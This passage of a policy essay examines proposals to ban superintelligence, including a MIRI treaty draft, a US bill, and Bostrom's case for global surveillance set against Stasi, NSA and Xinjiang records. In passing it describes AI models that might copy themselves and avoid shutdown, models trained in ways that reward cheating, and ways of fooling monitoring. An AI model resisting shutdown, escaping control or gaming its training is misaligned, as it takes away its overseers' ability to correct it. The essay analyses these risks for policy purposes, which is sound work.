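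The treaty's staff would divide the restricted work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research. An engineer who found a way to train a chatbot with a tenth of the computation would report it through a secure channel and could not publish it, and a professor could not teach it. Reading is not on the list of forbidden acts, though students might find little new research available.

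Scher and colleagues say banning research is normally a bad idea, but they give three reasons to make an exception for AI. First, steady progress would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous. Second, progress can jump suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may by itself have cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Third, a different approach to AI might need so little computing power that counting chips would no longer help.

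Scher and colleagues expect the law to deter most people. They think legal restrictions would "dramatically hamper" anyone who tried to continue, because researchers generally want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Each country would choose penalties strong enough to deter, and these might have to be severe. In a footnote, they suggest governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence at humanity's expense as a crime against humanity. Countries could also offer asylum to informants and find other work for AI researchers, as the West did for Soviet weapons scientists.

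How well monitoring researchers would work depends a good deal on how many people governments would need to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could regularly interview a group that small and notice if its members disappeared into a secret project. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics. Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers might escape notice.

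The threat of prison would probably deter a company researcher, who has a career to lose. It would do little to stop a secret state project, because the government responsible for prosecuting the researchers would be employing them. It also can't deter an AI system. If AI could do the research, a small group might make progress without recruiting anyone governments were watching.

Officials would also struggle to separate permitted research from prohibited research. A better method for making a model follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful. Forbidding such work would slow safety research during the years the ban was meant to give it, but if officials allowed it, developers could describe a lot of ordinary research as safety work. In the United States, a court might strike down the ban on publishing, since the 1979 case over an article about the hydrogen bomb did not settle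 whether the Constitution allows such a ban.

### What the agreement would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks to the agreement they propose. People would go without the benefits of more capable AI, and companies and financial markets would lose money. The United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak sensitive information. The agreement could also help an authoritarian government, because it would put AI hardware in fewer places and require officials to track training runs and researchers.

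They think the current course is more likely than a ban to lead to authoritarian rule, because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. But if it is decades away, the world would be accepting the new police powers now to guard against a much later danger. The draft requires a review every three years but does not specify how governments would give those powers up.

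Losing its lead in AI matters more to the United States than to most of the world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, another country would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. The United States would be giving up a lead that may be short but could become very large if AI took over the research.

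They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. They also propose a gradual route that starts with sharing information about data centres and giving advance notice of large training runs. That route would be much easier to negotiate, but AI would keep improving while the negotiators built trust.

### What could make restraint impossible

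A government might reasonably prefer to wait for clearer evidence of danger. Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI agreement, asks which developments would make it too late. He identifies 15 and sorts them by how hard they would be to reverse:

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new approaches to AI; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can survive without people |
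| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to track; many more chip makers; training across small sites; failed limits on research; dependence on AI; a more divided world |
| Reversible | Ways to fool the monitoring; lobbying by AI companies; countries refusing inspectors; no credible threat of punishment |

The most important of these is probably the creation of a dangerous model, because a ban would then have to control inference as well as training. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its developer couldn't prove to other countries that it had deleted every copy, since ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Monitors might catch attempts to take the model out of the building, but someone could have taken it before they arrived.

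If the developer or a thief published the model, restricting its use would be even harder. Barnett estimates that the best published models are around one terabyte in size. The largest cluster people could keep unregistered under the MIRI agreement would have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold such a model. The limit was meant to stop people from training dangerous models on small clusters, but they could still run one.

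A model that could copy itself to new machines and avoid being shut down would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a RAND study that considered extreme responses, such as closing down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. Even these might fail, because some data centres are protected against such pulses.

Barnett's definition counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help develop another that could harm many people, even if it couldn't harm them itself. Existing models may be close to this. Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 weren't obviously good enough at research for their use to need monitoring. By late 2026, Claude appeared to be speeding up research at Anthropic. If models like Claude can already speed up the path to superintelligence, an agreement that doesn't cover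 inference is no longer enough. Inspectors would have to check how people used the models, which is more intrusive and may be impossible for models that anyone can download.

Barnett admits there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model can set off dangerous progress without people. He concludes that governments should act early. This argument would have applied equally well five years ago and will apply five years from now, so a government can't use it to decide when to impose a ban. It better supports the measures he actually recommends, such as tracking chips, keeping chip making in a few places and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. These would have fairly small downsides even if governments never wanted a ban.

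### Christiano on slowing down and theft

In November 2026 Paul Christiano argued for slowing down because he put the risk from rushing ahead at about 50%, and because current training methods encourage models to cheat. More time would help if researchers used it to find methods that don't encourage cheating. Someone can accept this argument without accepting MIRI's proposal for a ban lasting decades, since a slowdown could be much shorter.

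He sees weak security as the obstacle, since someone might well steal a system that its developer was holding back. The risk grows with the delay. If the chance of theft were 3% a month, for example, it would be about 31% over one year and 52% over two. A careful company might then spend two years studying its model while a less careful thief used it.

A developer is better off delaying before it trains a model than after, because a trained model can be stolen. Anthropic postponed its next training run in November, partly to improve security. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after training it, so someone could still have stolen the model. A delay before training doesn't protect the techniques, which an employee can remember or a spy can copy, but it gives the developer time to improve its security while there is less to steal.

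### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left of American politics, want Congress to ban superintelligence without waiting for a treaty. Sanders' office announced their bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and they introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new regulator had written safety rules.

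The regulator would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by scientists. According to the sponsors' release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the department would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A company could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves it.

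The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the introduction of the bill. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their early one-page summary, included any system that people could easily modify to qualify. The two descriptions compare as follows:

| | Early September summary | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Ability compared with people | Matches or exceeds it | Exceeds it |
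| Range of abilities | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Threat to humanity | Can plan and carry out its disempowerment | Can destroy or disempower it |
| Threat to the government | Overthrowing or undermining it | Overthrowing it |

The early wording might well have covered existing models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. An AGI is as good as people at most cognitive tasks, so if Brockman was right, Astra matched people across a broad range and was a superintelligence under the summary's definition. The new agency might then have had to supervise the destruction of a product that companies were already using. The word "undermining" was also very broad, since an AI that wrote effective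 propaganda could undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it.

The September release describes a narrower ban, but it doesn't specify which humans a system would have to exceed. Today's best models can answer more questions about medicine, law and programming than an average person can, so a court that compared them with the average person might find them already illegal. They probably wouldn't be illegal if the standard were the best human in each field, since Claude still needed human supervision for all of the research that Anthropic measured. Most researchers define superintelligence by comparison with the best humans, and Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by adopting that definition.

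Even then, a developer might find out that a model was illegal only after training it. Scher and colleagues avoid this by assuming that anyone who trains a model with more operations than their limit allows, and without permission, is trying to build a superintelligence. A developer can count the operations beforehand and compare them with the limit. Arguably, a person who could face 20 years in prison should be able to know in advance whether training a model would be illegal.

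The pause could solve part of this problem by stopping developers before they get close to the line. But the sponsors' summary and release give no threshold for "advanced" AI, such as a number of operations or a score on a test. A low threshold would stop a large part of the industry, while a high one would let developers keep improving their models just below it. Casar also says that the bill would immediately halt certain dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of people. Depending on how a court read that, it could affect how Anthropic and OpenAI already do research.

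The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls. But until other countries agreed, the bill would bind only people and companies subject to American law. Scher and colleagues expect this kind of pause to gain about six months.

Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. But the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump has also resisted stronger oversight. By December 2026 the sponsors had very little time left, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to be introduced again.

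By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a statement by the campaign group ControlAI that describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Its supporters ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. The statement has no legal force and does not specify the definition, limits or penalties, which would have to be set in a future law.

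## Global surveillance as a means of prevention

Inspectors can enforce a ban by counting chips only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of them. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues for a ban but acknowledges that in ten years people may be able to do meaningful AI development on an ordinary laptop if chips and algorithms keep improving. The world has well over a billion personal computers, and from outside a house, a computer training a model looks much like one running a game. Enforcers would then have to watch what people did with their computers, possibly everywhere and all the time.

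The MIRI agreement restricts research partly so that global surveillance never becomes necessary. But if the restrictions came too late or didn't work, governments might have to choose between monitoring everyone and having a ban they couldn't enforce.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument about monitoring everyone is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one so far through luck rather than care, and that they cannot un-invent a technology.

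His main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard couldn't have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling some of them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, people would have wondered what it was hiding, and some would have worked it out. The police couldn't have collected all the glass either. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to blow up a city, but that would be enough to destroy many cities.

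Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

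The danger can take several forms:

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Who causes the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | A few people who want it |
| Powerful actors gain from doing great harm | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | States |
| Many people each gain from doing a little harm | Much worse global warming | Almost everyone |
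| A technology carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | People who thought it was safe |

In a footnote, Bostrom treats a race to superintelligence as a case of the second kind. If people could build superintelligence on laptops, the danger would be closer to the first kind, and in one way worse than easy bombs, because people could cause a catastrophe without intending to. Someone might train a superintelligence to get rich or cure a disease and be wrong about whether it is safe. The police would have to stop these people as well as the far smaller number who want to destroy a city.

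Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing what people want, extremely effective policing, and effective global governance. He thinks stopping all invention would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, though holding back a few especially dangerous technologies makes sense. Changing people's motives would achieve little if mass destruction were easy. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because one such person with a sufficiently destructive technology would be enough.

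That leaves policing and global governance, which Bostrom thinks could together deal with most of these dangers. Policing alone can't restrain a government that wants the technology for itself, and a secret AI project would most likely be run by a state. A ban on superintelligence is a form of Bostrom's first response, restricting technology, but enforcing it would require both policing and global governance once ordinary computers were enough to build superintelligence.

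### Monitoring everyone

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", using deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigator needs them, and both AI and people watch the officers for abuse.

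He calculates that a system costing about $140 per person per year would take less than 1% of the world's output. With 8 billion people, that's $1.12 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption about what falling prices might eventually allow, and he doesn't break it down into equipment, computing and staff. He suggests the system might even pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. But it would have to work in places without reliable electricity, and against people with a strong reason to cover the camera.

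For AI, the tags would have a big advantage over monitoring the internet, because encryption couldn't hide what people were doing. The cameras would record what they typed and what was on their screens. But the software, or the officer, would still have to judge whether a page of code was forbidden research or a student's homework.

Bostrom doesn't recommend building this system. He calls the possibility of a black ball a considerable reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but leaves open whether other reasons outweigh it. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages and warns readers not to conclude that he thinks they are minor. He would start with narrower measures, such as background checks on staff in some biology laboratories.

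The summary for policymakers in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* says that civilisation would need real-time surveillance of the whole world to have a general ability to cope with inventions that let individuals cause mass destruction. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that criticises the paper, defends Bostrom by pointing out that a disputed passage calls for mass surveillance only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions. That is a fair reading of the passage, but the claim in the summary is broader.

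Timing is the hardest part of Bostrom's argument to answer. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Governments could build the system beforehand and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler would only have to switch it on. He replies that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. That's possible, but governments have often expanded their powers in a crisis, regardless of what powers they already had, and they could do so much faster if the cameras were already in place.

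### False alarms and missed attempts

Even a very accurate system would flag many innocent people, because nearly everyone it watched would be innocent. If it wrongly flags one person in a million each day, it will produce 8,000 false alarms a day among 8 billion people. The burden changes a great deal with the error rate:

| Chance of a false alarm per person per day | False alarms a day | False alarms a year | Chance that a person has at least one in 80 years |
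|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 2.9 billion | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 29 million | 25% |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 2.9 million | 3% |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 29,000 | 0.03% |

Suppose one person in the world makes a real attempt each day and the system always catches it. If the system also falsely flags one person per million each day, only about 1 in 8,000 alarms would point to a real offender. That would be tolerable if officers responded only with a phone call, since a force of several thousand could handle the calls and most people would never get one. If officers instead arrested everyone flagged, they would arrest 2.9 million innocent people a year.

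Bostrom thinks that after bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing 100 innocent people for each real plotter. With one attempt a day, even this harsh standard would allow only 100 false alarms a day, or one for every 80 million people. He also suggests a gentler safeguard, in which 100 randomly chosen citizens watch each suspicious recording, anonymized, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them are worried. At 8,000 false alarms a day, this would require 800,000 viewings a day. At the highest rate in the table, it would require 800 million, or one for every ten people on Earth.

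Officials could reduce the false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more real attempts. If it catches each attempt with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all of *n* attempts is

$$P = d^{\,n}$$

If the chance of stopping each attempt (*d*) is 99.9%, the chance of stopping all of 1,000 attempts (*P*) is only 37%. Police who stopped 999 out of 1,000 murders would be doing extremely well, but a ban on superintelligence might fail because of a single missed attempt. Most attempts to build a superintelligence on a laptop would presumably fail anyway, so the calculation should count only those that would otherwise succeed, and nobody knows how many there would be.

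### What real surveillance has achieved

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988, according to BStU, the German authority that kept its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, so the Stasi had one employee or collaborator for every 57 people. To watch the whole world as closely, a similar organisation would need about 45 million employees and 95 million collaborators.

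The Stasi knew a great deal about the protests of 1989, but that knowledge could not save the government once East Germans could escape through Hungary and the country's leaders were unwilling to order a massacre. Catching one person with a laptop would be easier than holding back hundreds of thousands in the streets, but the Stasi's failure does show that a government can watch people closely and still be unable to control them.

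The damage outlasted the Stasi. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch compared parts of East Germany that had more informers with parts that had fewer. After reunification, people in the heavily watched areas trusted each other and public institutions less, had lower incomes, and were more exposed to unemployment. Bostrom suggests that surveillance could increase trust by making crime rare. The East German evidence suggests the opposite, although being watched by a camera may harm trust less than wondering which friend is an informer.

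Democracies have used mass surveillance too. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans who weren't suspected of anything. The records contained numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. Analysts could start with a suspect and search up to three steps outward, so if everyone had called 100 different people, one suspect would lead to a million others. Officials initially claimed that the NSA's surveillance programmes had helped to stop more than 50 terrorist plots. In 2014 a federal oversight board couldn't find a single case in which the phone records programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States.

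An NSA audit counted 2,776 breaches of the agency's rules or court orders in one year, most of them unintentional. The agency's inspector general told the Senate about 12 cases of deliberate misuse over roughly a decade, several by employees who spied on current or former lovers. Twelve is a small number for an agency with tens of thousands of staff, but it includes only the cases investigators discovered. Misuse was more common at the FBI. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of a foreign intelligence database, including searches for protesters and political donors.

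The American record is partly reassuring, because a leak, a free press and the courts exposed these programmes, and Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. But officials had kept that collection secret from the public for years, and the National Security Agency, despite its surveillance powers, failed to catch Snowden before he left the country with its files.

China has the most extensive surveillance system today, with several hundred million cameras by common estimates. In the Xinjiang region, the government treats the Uyghur population as a security threat. Leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 describe a police computer system there that combined data from checkpoints, phones and other sources. In one week of June 2017, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. The authorities sent 15,683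 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. Human Rights Watch examined the app that police used with the system and found that grounds for suspicion included using too much electricity and avoiding the front door.

About 10 million people live in southern Xinjiang, so the system flagged roughly 350 people per million each day, compared with one false alarm per million in the calculation above. At that rate, a worldwide system would flag about 2.8 million people a day. One week may be unrepresentative, and the authorities wanted to detain large numbers, so bad software doesn't fully explain the high rate. The case still shows that the people in charge decide how suspicious someone must be. The Chinese government says there have been no terrorist attacks in Xinjiang since early 2017, which outsiders can't easily verify. Even if this is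 true, the government achieved it by locking up a very large number of people who had done nothing violent.

Another Chinese case better shows what might happen to a system built for public safety. During the pandemic, people who might have been exposed to the virus got a red code on a phone app and couldn't travel freely. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of 1,317 bank customers red to stop them protesting about their frozen savings. The public found out, and the government punished five officials. This abuse was fairly mild, but officials took only about two years to turn a health measure against protesters.

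### Caplan on permanent totalitarianism

In these cases, people could learn about freer countries, and some could leave for one. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the existence of freer countries matters more than anything else. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he explains why the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended. War destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and China changed after new leaders came to power who were less willing to accept the sacrifices totalitarian rule required. Bad results don't explain the change, because Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their people starved.

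Caplan argues that senior officials gradually lost faith in their own system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, but it would then fall behind its rivals and perhaps become easy to conquer. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem. Its officials would have no better system to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries because it would have no rivals.

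Caplan thinks better surveillance alone probably wouldn't make a totalitarian regime last longer, since past ones already controlled their people well enough. The danger to them came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He worries more about technology that could reveal what officials really believe or keep a dictator alive indefinitely. A surveillance system with good AI might reveal officials' beliefs, because it would record all their private conversations.

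Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5%. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one. He admits that this is guesswork. If those were the only two possible outcomes, his estimates would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state, a figure he doesn't state. In a 2008 post for Econlib, he repeated his warning that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could create a greater one.

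Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes the related point that ordinary citizens can't "vote with their feet" against a government that rules everywhere. East Germany shows how much being able to leave can matter. Around 3 million people left before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and a reopened escape route helped bring down the government in 1989.

Caplan has few cases to work with, and he counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. North Korea has gone through two successions without becoming much freer, even though a rich democracy is next door, so the example of freer countries doesn't always weaken a totalitarian regime. Bostrom and Cirkovic also print a disagreement between Caplan and Bostrom. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does,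 and that a breakthrough in AI could let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan thought modern communications would prevent anyone from keeping such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. His view was easier to believe in 2008, before AI systems did much of the work of improving AI.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* divides the path to permanent rule into two steps, gaining dominance over much of the world and then entrenching it against rivals, internal resistance and social change. A superintelligence might help with both, and so might a worldwide surveillance agency. A ban enforced by such an agency could therefore remove one route to permanent tyranny and open another. An agreement that only requires counting chips seems unlikely to open a new route, because it would leave nearly 200 countries with their own laws and newspapers.

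Universal monitoring is much harder to reconcile with Caplan's argument. Bostrom writes that if one misuse of a technology could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for any state to refuse to monitor its citizens, even on grounds of personal freedom. Other states would have reason to force it to comply. A country that refused would be the kind of free society Caplan wants to preserve as a comparison and a refuge.

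### The power of whoever watches

The strongest objection to global surveillance is that the enforcer would gain the unchecked power that the ban was meant to keep from everyone. Its staff would know what opposition politicians were planning, which officials were talking to journalists, and what every judge was ashamed of. Whoever directed the enforcer could use this information to destroy rivals before they acted.

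AI would make this worse because a small group might be able to run the surveillance. The Stasi needed tens of thousands of employees, but in Bostrom's system, software would do most of the watching.

The enforcer would also need an enormous amount of computing power. If, purely for illustration, one data-centre chip could follow 100 people at once, following everyone would take 80 million chips. That is 800 times as many as in the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues want inspectors to find on the first day of a ban. The enforcer could use the same hardware to train the system it was forbidding everyone else to train, and nobody would be able to inspect the enforcer.

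### Can monitoring stay limited?

If Anyone Builds It replies that governments already ban dangerous technologies, that one more ban would add very little to their power, and that nuclear treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. This is convincing if inspectors only have to enforce the ban in a few thousand data centres. But a ban gives the state more power when the police have to do more to enforce it. Nuclear controls affect few people because hardly anyone has enriched uranium. Drug laws also ban only a short list of things, but people can make, hide and carry drugs almost anywhere, and American police made more than a million drug arrests a year for decades. Forbidden AI research on laptops would be more like drugs than uranium, and even easier to hide.

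If Anyone Builds It also argues that monitoring can stay on the chips, provided that governments act soon and stop both chips and algorithms from improving. This is probably right for the first years of a ban. After that, everything depends on whether the limits on research hold, and enforcing those limits means paying attention to at least some people. Scher and colleagues' estimates of how many people have the relevant skills, combined with one false alarm per million people a day, give:

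| Who is watched | Number of people | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | One every 200 days |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | One every two weeks |
| People who know the basics (assuming 30 million) | 30 million | 30 a day |
| Everyone | 8 billion | 8,000 a day |

Watching 5,000 well-paid specialists would intrude on their lives, but it wouldn't be a police state, and many people with access to military secrets accept similar monitoring. A government that began with these specialists would be under pressure to watch more people every time someone it wasn't watching made a discovery.

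The third reply is technical. Bostrom describes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must all give permission before the system operates, and officials see only the information they need for a legitimate purpose. Engineers can already split a digital key so that, for example, any five of seven holders must cooperate to unlock a recording. If *k* of *n* holders must agree and each is corrupt with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that enough of them are corrupt to misuse the system is

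$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

With *p* = 10%, requiring five of seven holders to agree lowers the risk to about 0.02%, compared with 10% for a single holder. However, any three holders can then block an urgently needed search, which would happen in about 2.6% of cases if each wrongly refuses 10% of the time. The bigger weakness is that these figures assume the holders act independently. If one government appoints all seven, or can threaten their families, the risk rises back towards 10%. Seven holders from rival countries would be safer, though they might refuse each other's requests for political reasons.

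Privacy-preserving monitoring is much more promising for chips than for people. Splitting the key limits who can see a recording, but someone also has to decide what counts as a breach. A meter that reports only whether a chip was used in a large training run would be as narrow as the American missile sensor of the 1980s, and it would reveal little else about the chip's owner. A camera around someone's neck records everything, so only the software would limit it to AI research, and whoever controlled the software could make it flag political meetings too.

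Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a surveillance system that works well and is somewhat resistant to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. He adds that even if nobody corrupted the system, it might inspire other governments to build their own without the same safeguards.
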